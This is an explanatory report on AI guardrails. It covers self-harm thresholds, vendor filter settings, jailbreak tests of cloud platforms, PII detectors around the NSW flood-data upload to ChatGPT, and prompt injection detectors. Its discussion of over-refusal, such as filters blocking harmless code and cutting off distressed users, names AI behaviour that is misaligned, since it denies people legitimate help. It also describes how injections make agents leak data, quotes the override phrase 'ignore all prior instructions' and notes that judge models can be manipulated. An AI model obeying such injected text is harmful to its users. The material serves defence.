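| Internal drafting tool | 0.7 | Reminds the official of the agency's crisis procedure and continues |
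| Public enquiry bot | 0.5 | Shows a fixed message with a crisis line and offers to connect the user with a person |
| Youth counselling service | 0.2 | Continues the conversation, gives crisis information and alerts a counsellor |

The drafting tool's user is probably an official who has pasted in a letter from a member of the public and needs help replying. Blocking the text would delay the reply. The reminder is useful because the official may not deal with such letters often.

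The enquiry bot might answer questions about housing grants, so it should not try to counsel anyone. Its off-topic filter would probably also flag a message about self-harm, and the usual response, "I can only help with housing", would be a terrible reply. The self-harm rule should therefore take priority over the off-topic rule.

The youth service exists for people who write messages like this. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusing to continue a mental health conversation can be a safety failure, because it cuts off support and can make people ashamed to disclose anything again. Under the blocking rule, a refusal would need a high threshold because wrongly refusing a distressed teenager does serious harm. An alert can have a low threshold because a false alarm takes a counsellor only a minute or two.

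Some products make refusal even more damaging. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* warns that its Granite Guardian filter checks the whole chat history, so once it flags a message, every later message in the conversation also fails. If such a filter were set to block, the teenager would be locked out until they started a new chat.

LionGuard's categories are also a poor fit for counselling. Level 1 self-harm covers both users who admit to suicidal thoughts and users who encourage someone else to self-harm. A counselling service should keep talking to the first group and stop the second, but no threshold on a single score can separate them.

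Farinhas and colleagues trained a more specialised classifier for the health company Sword Health. It uses the earlier conversation to help distinguish safe messages from those that suggest a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Psychologists playing patients wrote the test conversations, and other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the messages. At a setting that caught 90% of the risky messages, the larger version of the classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones, compared with 6.6% for the best general-purpose filter tested. Only about 42 messages were risky, so a few different examples could change the comparison.

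The team also tested an alternative to blocking. When the classifier flagged a message from a simulated patient, the system instructed the chatbot to respond to the crisis. With one underlying model, the chatbot failed to do so in 7.6% of conversations, down from 25.1%.

### Amazon measures confidence, Azure measures severity

Commercial filters also have settings for each category, but the settings don't all measure the same thing. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the operator can choose a strength of none, low, medium or high. The low setting blocks only content that the filter classifies as harmful with the highest confidence.

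Azure AI Content Safety rates content as safe or as low, medium or high severity, and the operator chooses the level at which blocking begins. A filter based on confidence could block "You're an idiot" even at low strength because the message is unmistakably an insult, while a severity threshold of medium could let it through because the insult is mild. LionGuard combines the two approaches in its two-level categories by giving a probability for each level of severity.

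The categories differ too. Tan and colleagues list hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm for Azure, and hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct for Amazon. Because Amazon's list has no self-harm category, an operator cannot set up the three applications through its category strengths alone and would need a custom rule or another filter.

### What the strictest settings block

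Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three major cloud platforms with every safety filter turned on at the strictest settings. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports the results. The platforms, which Unit 42 did not name, all used the same underlying language model. The team finished the tests before 10 March 2025.

The team sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from a public collection. It had picked the jailbreaks because they had worked before. The input filters blocked the following numbers:

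| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) |

Another table in the same article implies that Platform 1 blocked 72 jailbreaks, not 65, but it comes last either way.

Every platform blocked harmless code review prompts. These were the only harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked, and 25 of those that Platform 3 blocked. One contained an ordinary Python script for turning data into charts. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassified code as an exploit. Platform 3 also blocked 95 maths questions, so it would be a poor choice for a statistics office.

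Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. At those rates, in the earlier service with 100 attacks among a million requests, Platform 3 would catch fewer than two extra attacks and block about 125,000 extra harmless requests. It would be the better choice only if a miss were at least about 77,000 times as bad as a false positive.

The language model's own safety training further reduces the benefit of input filters. With the filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, so a filter could have helped in only 14 cases. An older or less carefully trained model would depend more on its filters.

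Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products. The platforms are anonymous, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose between them. The results are more useful as a warning not to assume that the strictest setting is the safest. Platforms 2 and 3 were both at their strictest settings, yet one blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts as the other.

### Minority languages and sensitive subjects

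Critics say strict filters work badly for people who speak minority languages or need to discuss sensitive subjects. Making a filter stricter helps little if it is inaccurate in the language, because it will block more harmless messages and still miss abuse that a native speaker would recognise at once.

Tan and colleagues had native speakers write 391 test messages in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The table gives the percentage each system classified correctly. The last row is for a hypothetical filter that flags everything.

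| System | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 40.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.2 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 59.8 | 65.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 53.8 | 39.8 | 36.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 22.2 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Flag everything | 83.8 | 83.7 | 66.7 |

LionGuard 2 scores highest among the real systems in Chinese and Malay, but the imaginary filter beats it in Malay because most of the test messages were harmful. Only 82 of the 391 messages were safe, too few to tell how often any of these systems would block a safe message. LionGuard 2 did poorly in Tamil, classifying only 44 of 108 messages correctly.

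GovTech addresses the language problem with local training data, and there is good evidence that this works for Singlish. A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one of the same design trained only on public English datasets. But when the team added Malay and Tamil machine translations of the Singlish comments, the F1 on one Tamil test fell from 50.9 to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the offensive meaning. Until GovTech has enough real Tamil examples, agencies with Tamil-speaking users should use another filter for Tamil messages.

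Under LionGuard 2's labelling instructions, abuse of gay people counts as an insult instead of hate. This is because the instructions' list of protected traits, taken from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, includes race, religion and disability but not sexuality. The first LionGuard did treat sexual orientation as protected, according to GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails*. An agency that blocks hateful content but allows insults would now let this abuse through unless it changed its settings.

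GovTech's other approach is to stack several filters that each rarely flag harmless messages, and to act when any of them flags a message. For example, three filters that each catch 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones would together catch 93.6% and wrongly flag about 0.3%, if their errors were independent.

Examples in *LionGuard* (2024) suggest that local and general filters make different mistakes. The first version of LionGuard caught a post that used "CECA", the name of a trade agreement with India, as a slur, while three general filters missed it. But LionGuard missed a post calling permanent residents "leeches", which two of those filters caught. Filters can also share a weakness. Unit 42 found that jailbreaks disguised as role play made up most of the misses on all three platforms, so stacking those platforms' filters would help less than the calculation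 suggests.

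## The New South Wales data upload: warning about personal data or blocking it

In March 2025, a contractor at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a government agency in the Australian state of New South Wales, uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT. The people in the spreadsheet had applied to the Resilient Homes Program, which the state set up after the 2022 floods and which offers to buy flood-prone homes or help pay to rebuild or raise them, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

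The agency disclosed the upload on 6 October 2025, almost seven months later. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and the agency initially estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected (NSW Reconstruction Authority, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*). Forensic analysts then reduced the number to 2,031 (NSW Reconstruction Authority, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*).

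The data included names, contact details, home or mailing addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances. It did not include bank details or passport, driver's licence, tax file or Medicare card numbers. The agency has found no evidence that the data is public or that a third party has accessed it.

Officials told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor downloaded the file from Salesforce, a customer database, and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, which broke government IT policy (Butcher, *New details emerge on RA data breach*, 2026). They said internal monitoring detected the file, but the contractor did not hand over the correct files at first, and the agency had to hire specialists to work out whose data had left the agency. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, said in her statement on the day of the disclosure that she heard about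 the breach only on 7 July (*Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, 2025).

The agency has since written a data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan, expanded staff training, tightened access permissions and limited manual downloads from its main systems. It has also introduced controls that block uploads of personal information to AI tools. These controls are an input guardrail and depend on software that can recognise personal data.

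### Patterns and checksums

A pattern search for payment cards typically looks for 16 digits in a row. Many detectors then apply a checksum, a sum that a genuine number must satisfy. Payment cards use the Luhn check. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers often use in tests, it works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
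2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit above 9. There are none here.
3. Add up the results. The doubled digits give 8 + 14 = 22, and the eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

The check catches any single mistyped digit, but about one in ten random numbers passes it. A shop with 16-digit order numbers would therefore see about a tenth of them flagged as cards.

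Context words can settle such cases. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from the technology company Cisco. The detector's rules do not count 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a card number if it is described as an order number, but they do count 1234-5678-9012-3456 if it is described as a credit card number, even though its Luhn total of 64 fails the checksum. Hsu and Berlin leave the checksum to a later step because an operator may still want to review invalid or partly masked numbers.

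### Names and addresses

Detectors find names and addresses with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels each piece of text based on the words around it. One recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

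In a simplified example, "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the model labels "Ben" as the beginning of a person's name and "Morgan" as its end. It labels "lives" and "at" as background, and "12", "3rd" and "St." as the beginning, middle and end of an address. Viterbi decoding then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text and rules out impossible ones, such as a name that ends before it begins. The operator can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

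### Scoring by context

Finding a name or date doesn't settle whether it is sensitive. "July 1" identifies nobody, but "Mark Smith's birthday is July 1st" gives away something about a particular person. OneShield, IBM's guardrail system, therefore adds a scoring step. Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models*, describe how it looks for related items within a set distance of each other and assigns one of three levels:

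| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive identifiers | A passport number |
| 2 | Personal details linked to a name | A name with a date of birth |
| 3 | Details not linked to anyone | A city or date on its own |

A separate policy then determines whether to pass, mask or block the text, so an operator can change how the system handles birthdays without retraining the detector.

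Context rules are hard to apply consistently. In one IBM example, OneShield masks the name and birth date of James Simons, a well-known investor. In another, from *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it leaves Barack Obama's name and birth date unmasked because he is a public figure. The same set of examples includes the sentence "The account balance as of March 5 was $12,000", for which the listed action is to mask the date but not the balance, which is surely the more private detail.

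### What the detectors miss

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter scored an F1 of 96 on a large synthetic benchmark. It did worse in an independent evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), which covered 32 benchmarks. Its F1 was 85.5 on one set of synthetic personal data and 46.4 on synthetic medical consultations. Presidio, a widely used open-source detector that Microsoft originally developed, scored 43.1 and 27.3 on the same two tests.

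Uppala's results also vary with the kind of data. The table gives Privacy Filter's F1 for four kinds that were probably in the flood spreadsheet:

| Kind of data | Customer support messages | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 97.5 | 50.4 |
| Phone numbers | 92.0 | 48.5 |
| Names | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| Postal addresses | 30.4 | 45.6 |

These scores are somewhat harsh because a detection counts only if it starts and ends at exactly the right character. A filter that masks "Mr Ben Morgan" instead of "Ben Morgan" has protected the name, but the detection is marked wrong. False positives are a more serious problem. On the medical text, Privacy Filter found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of what it flagged was correct by the benchmark's labels.

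Other open detectors have similar trouble with specialised text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduces a small multilingual detector and reports its detection rates as 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text. Older detectors from the same family had rates between 31% and 43%.

Larger models can do better. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 70.2 on the medical consultations in Uppala's tests. But using it as a filter means sending the unmasked text to an outside company, which the operator often wants to prevent.

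Cisco's detector is very good at finding identifiers with a recognisable format. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that, for any one category, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that threshold, Cisco's detector found 97.6% of the card numbers in a multilingual benchmark, compared with 68.5% for a detector from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It takes about 20 milliseconds per input on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter. Because the 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, the overall false positive rate could reach 1.2% with 12 categories switched on.

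None of those 12 categories covers names, postal addresses or health. In the flood spreadsheet, Cisco's detector could have found email addresses and phone numbers, but it would have missed "uses a wheelchair" or "behind on the mortgage". Privacy Filter has no category for health either.

Detectors are also less accurate in some languages. For three types of identifier, Cisco's detector found every English example that both sets of labels agreed on, but only 65% of those in each of Hindi and Telugu. On a test of personal names in general text, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 39.7 in English to 3.8 in Farsi and 2.7 in Ukrainian.

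A buyer should be wary of comparing scores from different tests. Presidio's F1 for names was 91 in IBM's comparison, yet its overall F1 was only 13.9 in *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several public datasets. Even the same output can get very different scores when the labels change. Cisco's detection rate for social security numbers was 92.3% with Cisco's own labels and 23.7% with the benchmark's original ones. Hsu and Berlin found that many of the original labels had little basis in the text. For example, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" counted as containing a passport number.

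*REDACT* (2026), a benchmark of 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, points out that earlier public benchmarks did not record whether a text disclosed real personal data or only mentioned a hypothetical or already redacted example. A filter that cannot tell the difference will interrupt people who are writing instructions or test data.

### Masking needs better detection than blocking

A detector with poor accuracy on individual names could still have recognised that the flood spreadsheet was full of personal data. If it found only one name in a hundred, it would probably still find about 20 among 2,031 people, which is enough to block the file or show a warning.

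Masking needs a much more accurate detector, because every name the detector misses is still uploaded. A detector that found 98% of the names would leave about 40 people exposed, and one that found 90% would leave about 200. Even masking every name may not be enough if an address and a health condition remain in the same row.

For a spreadsheet, deleting whole columns is safer. If the contractor wanted help sorting cases by type of damage, for instance, ChatGPT did not need the columns for names, phone numbers or dates of birth. A detector would then only have to check free-text columns, such as case notes.

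If every name is replaced with the same placeholder, a model reading a medical letter can no longer tell the patient from the doctor. OneShield avoids this by replacing names with pseudonyms. It also replaces passport and Social Security numbers with hashes, which are codes calculated from the original number. Hashing alone is weak protection for short numbers. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so somebody who knows the method can hash all one billion possibilities and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

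### When the task needs the data

A clinical assistant cannot check a prescription without the patient's age, weight, diagnoses and other medicines. A guardrail that blocked health details would make the assistant useless, and one that masked them could be dangerous because the assistant might recommend a drug the patient is allergic to. The assistant rarely needs the patient's name, address or insurance number, so masking those is a better choice.

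De Bourcy and colleagues advise extra caution in medical, legal, financial and government work because missed personal data can expose someone, while too much masking can remove facts that a reviewer needs. They recommend testing the filter on the organisation's own text and keeping human review.

The same personal detail can be necessary for one request and irrelevant to another. A housing officer who asks for a letter to an applicant needs it to include the applicant's name and address, but an officer who asks for a summary of common complaints needs neither. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether systems can find the personal data in a description and decide which items the user's question requires, so that a filter can mask the rest. For a simple letter, the operator can avoid the problem by using placeholders and filling in the real name and address after the model has answered.

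The choice between warning and blocking also depends on where the text goes. A hospital might allow staff to send health details to a model on its own computers, allow sending them to an outside provider only under a contract that limits storage, and block them from public websites. It would need to read the contract carefully because some providers keep prompts for safety monitoring.

If a guardrail treats types of data differently, its detector must also categorise them correctly. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a guardrail that blocks tax numbers but only monitors phone numbers. NVIDIA's detector labelled a Hindi speaker's tax number as a bank routing code. A guardrail set to block only tax numbers would have let this number through, even though the detector had found it.

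### When a warning is enough

Warnings suit cases where the user can judge better than the software whether the data belongs in the request. For example, an official may have a good reason to paste in one resident's email, and it takes a few seconds to read a short warning and consider whether the resident's name is necessary.

A warning works only if people respond by removing the data or cancelling the upload. Detector benchmarks measure only what a filter finds, so an operator has to measure how often its own staff heed warnings, for example in a trial. Staff will probably heed a smaller share if most warnings are wrong, as they could be for a medical team using Privacy Filter at its default settings.

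The blocking rule can be extended to include warnings. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request costs 1, wrongly warning about it costs 0.1, and letting through personal data that should have stayed inside costs 9. The best action then depends on the probability that the flagged text contains such data, and on how many people heed the warning:

| Share who heed the warning | Let through | Warn | Block |
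|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 1.4% | 1.4% to 33% | Above 33% |
| 50% | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 20% | Below 5.3% | 5.3% to 11% | Above 11% |

Warnings are useful over a wide range of probabilities only if most people heed them. The range also narrows as mistakes become more serious. If a mistake is given a weight of 999 and 80% of people heed the warning, blocking is better than warning once the probability that the file contains personal data exceeds 0.45%. The probability is far higher than that for a file in which the detector has found hundreds of names.

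An operator could therefore warn about one person's details and block anything that appears to contain the details of more than, say, 20 people. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but counting people is simple, and the harm grows with the number of people affected.

Holding a request until somebody approves it is a compromise between warning and blocking. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's use of this approach on an open-source project, where the OneShield system checked contributions from the public and held any it flagged until a person had reviewed them. The system flagged about 100 of more than 1,200 contributions (8.25%), and the reviewers confirmed the violations.

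IBM estimates that this saved over 300 hours in three months, at 15 minutes per manual review. That is roughly the time needed to review every contribution, so the estimate doesn't subtract the 26 hours or so spent reviewing the flagged ones. Even so, manual review is practical for a team that gets one flag a day, but not for a public chatbot that gets thousands an hour.

### What would have stopped the upload

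A guardrail inside an approved AI tool would have done nothing, whatever its settings, because the contractor used a personal account on a public website. To affect the upload, the check had to be on the agency's computers, in the browser or on the network. The table shows what each action would probably have done there:

| Action | Result | Would it have stopped the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The data leaves, and the agency has a record of it | No |
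| Warn | The contractor decides whether to continue | Perhaps |
| Mask | ChatGPT gets the file with most identifiers removed | No, but it would have exposed less |
| Hold for approval | A manager sees a file about thousands of flood victims | Almost certainly |
| Block | The file stays on the agency's computer | Yes |

The agency's monitoring worked much like logging, since it detected the file but did not prevent the upload. A warning might have stopped the upload if the contractor did not know the policy or had not thought about what was in the file. It would have been less likely to stop someone who knew the policy and was in a hurry.

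Blocking is the right choice for this file. The data concerned thousands of people, it was going to a personal account outside the agency's control, and almost any legitimate task could have used a version without names. False positives would also do little harm, because few employees need to send a file like this to a public chatbot.

The block covers only devices and networks that the agency controls, so a contractor who can copy the file to a home computer can still upload it from there. Restricting downloads prevents this without needing a detector. The agency says it has limited manual downloads from systems such as SmartyGrants, its grants software. The file in this case came from Salesforce, so similar limits are needed there.

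An agency that blocks public chatbots should also give staff an approved one. Otherwise, staff who need help may turn to their phones, where the agency has no guardrails. In the approved tool, the agency can use milder actions, such as masking and warnings, because it has more control over where the text goes.

### Privacy law and the choice of action

Many privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), include a principle of data minimisation, which means using only the personal data that a task requires. This principle is a reason to mask names when a legitimate task doesn't need them. It also supports letting health details through to a clinical assistant that needs them, provided the hospital has a lawful basis for using the data.

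Privacy laws differ in what counts as enough protection. The GDPR still protects pseudonyms, according to *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs*, because somebody may be able to trace them back to a person. The IBM paper describes California's privacy law as more permissive. OneShield's policy manager can apply different rules to the same detections depending on the jurisdiction, so a company could replace Californian customers' names with pseudonyms and remove European customers' names entirely.

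Breach notification laws add a strong reason to stop data before it leaves. The NSW Reconstruction Authority reported the upload to the state's Privacy Commissioner under the Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act. The Act also requires agencies to keep a public register of certain notices about breaches likely to cause someone serious harm. The authority published its entry on 26 March 2026, more than a year after the upload.

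If a guardrail blocks a file, there is normally no disclosure to report. If it only logs the upload, or the user ignores a warning, the organisation may have to notify everyone in the file. Masking reduces the number of people exposed, but the organisation still has to find out whose data the filter missed.

That work is a large part of the burden when a guardrail misses personal data. The Reconstruction Authority hired forensic analysts, contacted everyone involved in the program, arranged identity support and counselling, and commissioned an independent review. It also promised to pay reasonable costs if anyone had to replace identity documents. The response was this extensive even though the agency believes the risk of misuse is low.

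No detector guarantees compliance. De Bourcy and colleagues describe Privacy Filter as an aid to data minimisation and warn against using it to claim that text is anonymous.

### Does the guardrail create a new store of personal data?

Privacy advocates can reasonably object that a system that scans and logs every prompt collects the data it is meant to protect. People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their colleagues. Thieves would want a log of those messages, and managers could use it to monitor staff.

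Such a log can be put to new uses, as happened at IBM. DeLuca and colleagues had access to an internal log of more than 156 million prompts and model responses. To build a self-harm detector, they ran an early classifier over the log and had people label the messages it flagged. This probably improved the detector, but it also meant that staff read messages that seemed to be about self-harm. Employees may not expect that when they type into a chatbot at work.

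However, scanning software can check text in memory and discard it without keeping a log. A small detector such as Privacy Filter can run on the user's own computer, so the unmasked text need not go to a scanning service. These measures remove most of the objection to scanning, although an employer can still misuse a record of who set off the filter.

Some logging is worthwhile, because the Reconstruction Authority's long delay shows what can happen when an organisation doesn't know which data has left. But the log doesn't need to contain the text. For a blocked file, it could record the time, the user's account, the destination, the action taken and the detector's count of about 2,000 names. Security staff could use that record to investigate without seeing the names.

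After an upload, the log can include a hash of the whole file. Unlike a hashed Social Security number, a large spreadsheet is practically impossible to guess from its hash. If the contractor hands over the wrong file, staff can tell within seconds because the hashes differ. Once they have the right one, they can read the names from the agency's own copy, which it already has to protect.

The operator should delete even this limited log after a fixed period and restrict who can read it. If investigators sometimes need the original text, the system can store it for flagged uploads only, encrypt it and require a second person to approve access. For a public chatbot that people use to discuss their health, it is better not to store the text unless the law or a specific safety duty requires it.

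## Two prompt injection detectors: a small-business platform and LlamaFirewall

Unlike a payment card number, which is sensitive wherever it appears, a sentence can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. "Send the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but a prompt injection when an agent finds it on a web page while comparing hotel prices. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, so the wording alone often doesn't show which is which. Jailbreaks instead exploit how easily a user's own instructions can mislead a model, according to the survey *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024).

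The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard detector had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident. Meta dropped the label from Prompt Guard 2 because the category was "too broad to be useful", according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Web pages and emails are full of instructions, such as "click here to unsubscribe", and hardly any of them are attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, so other checks have to catch politely worded injections.

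### Five depths of detection

A fixed-pattern scanner is the simplest detector. It searches for known phrases, such as "ignore all prior instructions", and a developer can add a new phrase in minutes. Meta recommends such scanners for quickly matching known attacks, secrets and unwanted phrases. However, a fixed-pattern scanner misses reworded attacks and flags a news article that quotes a known phrase.

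A small trained classifier handles new wording better because it learns from examples. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on harmless web text and prompts, known injections and jailbreaks, and attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. Meta also added a training penalty to stop the classifier from fitting the harmless examples too closely. On a private set of direct jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% at a 1% false positive rate, up from 21.2% for the first version. A version about a quarter of the size detected 88.7%. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* suggests the smaller version for developers with little computing power who need only English.

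These results seem to conflict with *From Detection to Decision*, in which two versions of Prompt Guard each missed more than 90% of attacks. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, since Meta adjusted it to give 1% false positives and the other study reported the default settings. The attacks also differed, as Meta used direct jailbreaks, which often contain telltale phrases, while the other study used a mixture of test sets.

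Long documents produce more false positives. Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer text into segments and checking them in parallel. A web page of 5,000 tokens becomes ten segments. If each segment has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the page has a 9.6% chance, and an agent that reads 20 such pages has an 87% chance of encountering at least one false flag. To keep the rate at 1% per page, the operator would need a false-flag rate of about 0.1% per segment.

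A large language model can also act as a judge, as in the guardrails that Jawad and colleagues certify. It should be better at distinguishing a security newsletter that quotes an injection from a page that contains a real one. But the judge also reads the attacker's text, so an injection could manipulate it too.

Smaller language models can do the same job after extra training, although the public training data is often poor. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a guard from the company FutureAGI that uses Gemma 3n, a small Google model. Before training it, they had a larger model recheck the labels on 48,218 texts, about an eighth of which concerned prompt injection. The recheck changed 20.9% of the labels, 97% of them from violation to harmless. Many of the original labels were based on keywords, so a detector trained on them would learn to flag harmless text that contained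 those words.

PGuard, a guardrail from Alibaba, reads the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model calculates as it processes a prompt. The system takes activations from selected layers, gives each layer a weight that can change from one token to the next, and passes the result to a small classifier (Alibaba AAIG, 2026). The classifier scores the prompt before the model begins its answer. It adds little computation because the model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text.

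PGuard is a general safety filter, however, and its results on prompt injection are mixed. On the injection part of CyberSecEval 3, a security benchmark from Meta, its versions had F1 scores between 42.1 and 69.6, while the best separate guard models tested had 61.5. PGuard's versions also flagged between 7.0% and 9.6% of harmless requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. PGuard works only on models whose activations the operator can read, so a shop that uses GPT through an API would have to rely on the provider for this kind of check.

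The deepest check, AlignmentCheck in Meta's LlamaFirewall, examines what an agent does after reading the text. It uses a large model to compare the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's original request, as *Cybersecurity for Agents* explains. If the user asked for a beach holiday and the agent starts to send somebody the user's passport scan, the check can stop it even if the injection sounded innocent. In Red Hat's terms, this is a runtime guardrail because it acts after the model has read the input. It is relevant to input guardrails because it can catch injections that every input check has missed.

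Speed and cost do not rise steadily with depth:

| Check | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Too little to notice | Almost nothing |
| Small classifier | 19 or 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens, depending on size | $0.04 per million tokens |
| Large model as judge | One more model call | Up to 1.7 times the cost of running the main model |
| Model's activations | Up to 2.4% | 0.8% to 2.3% less output from the same hardware |
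| Agent's actions | 10 to 18.5 seconds per task | 0.4 to 1.2 cents per task |

Meta measured the small classifier's times on a data-centre graphics processor. The price is for the larger version and comes from *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a product page from Groq, which runs models for other businesses. At that price, screening a million messages of 200 tokens each costs about $8. The figures for the judge and activations come from Alibaba's tests, which ran PGuard on a 122-billion-parameter model. The last row is based on three systems that monitor agents, listed in Wizwand's *Malicious activity detection on AgentDojo*, a collection of benchmark results. A 10-second delay matters little in an hour-long task, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's reply would notice it.

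### A chatbot platform for small businesses

Few small businesses can afford the deeper checks or have anybody to maintain them. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that lets a small business set up a customer support chatbot without writing code. Many businesses share a group of inexpensive machines, because many cannot afford to rent graphics processors in the cloud around the clock. The platform keeps each business's software and data separate so that one hijacked chatbot does not expose another company's customers.

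The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An injection can therefore arrive in the customer's message or in a document. The platform screens documents for obvious personal data before adding them to the search index. It also has two defences against injection.

The team used GenTel-Shield, a trained detector, without further tuning. It checks the message and the retrieved passages. If it finds an attack, it blocks the input before the model receives it, which also saves the cost of generating an answer.

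The other defence is a guard prompt, a set of rules in the system prompt. Xie and colleagues present it as a limit on the chatbot's behaviour, but the version they publish in effect uses the chatbot's own model to detect attacks. It instructs the model to treat the user's text as untrusted, label it as an attack or harmless, and politely refuse attacks. Signs of an attack include requests to ignore earlier rules, reveal hidden information or use tools for something beyond the question.

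The model judges and answers the message in the same call, so the shop does not pay for a second one. The guard prompt increased response times by 3.5% to 13%, depending on the model and hardware. The team did not measure the delay from GenTel-Shield.

Xie and colleagues tested the platform with All Table Sports Australia, an online retailer. They used 250 harmless questions from the company's support records and 250 attacks adapted from the research project that produced GenTel-Shield. The ranges in the table cover three models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the much smaller Ministral-3B. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

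| Defence | Attacks caught (of 250) | Harmless questions flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1–3 | 0 |
| Guard prompt | 249–250 | 0 |
| GenTel-Shield | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

The test counted detections. A model can ignore an injection without flagging it, so the top row does not mean that nearly every attack succeeded against an unprotected model.

Xie and colleagues favour combining the guard prompt with GenTel-Shield, but the detector added very little in this test. With two of the three models, the guard prompt had already caught every attack, and GenTel-Shield only wrongly flagged a genuine customer. With GPT-4.1-mini, it caught one attack that the guard prompt had missed.

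The better argument for the detector is that the guard prompt may not work as well against new attacks or for other kinds of business. The team refined the prompt by repeatedly testing it against known injection patterns, and warns of this limitation. GenTel-Shield needs no such tuning, which is useful on a platform whose customers have no security staff. It also covers retrieved documents, whereas the published guard prompt tells the model to judge only the user's input.

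Some of the guard prompt's rules could annoy real customers. One rule treats an attempt to force a fixed output, such as "reply with only X", as a sign of an attack, but a customer might reasonably write "reply with only the price, please". None of the 250 harmless questions caused a false positive, but by the formula for certifying a missed-attack rate, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.2%. The same limit applies to the missed-attack rate when a defence catches all 250 attacks.

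The retailer's chatbot belongs in the moderate tier. It answers questions about products and policies, and Xie and colleagues say the platform is not for high-stakes decisions without a person involved. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 10%. With one attack per 1,000 messages and GenTel-Shield's error rates in the test, about 17% of its flags would be correct, which is enough to justify blocking. With one attack per 10,000 messages, only 2% would be correct, and the shop should log the flags instead. The false positive rate in the test is based on a single flagged question, so a shop should measure its own rate before choosing between blocking and logging.

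### LlamaFirewall: a second check after the first one misses

An agent with tools needs more protection than a chatbot that only answers questions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's open-source guardrail system as a final layer of defence for agents. The system includes Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield, which looks for security flaws in code that an agent writes. Meta uses the system in its own products, although the team described AlignmentCheck as "still experimental" at the time of release.

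Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads reviews while planning a holiday:

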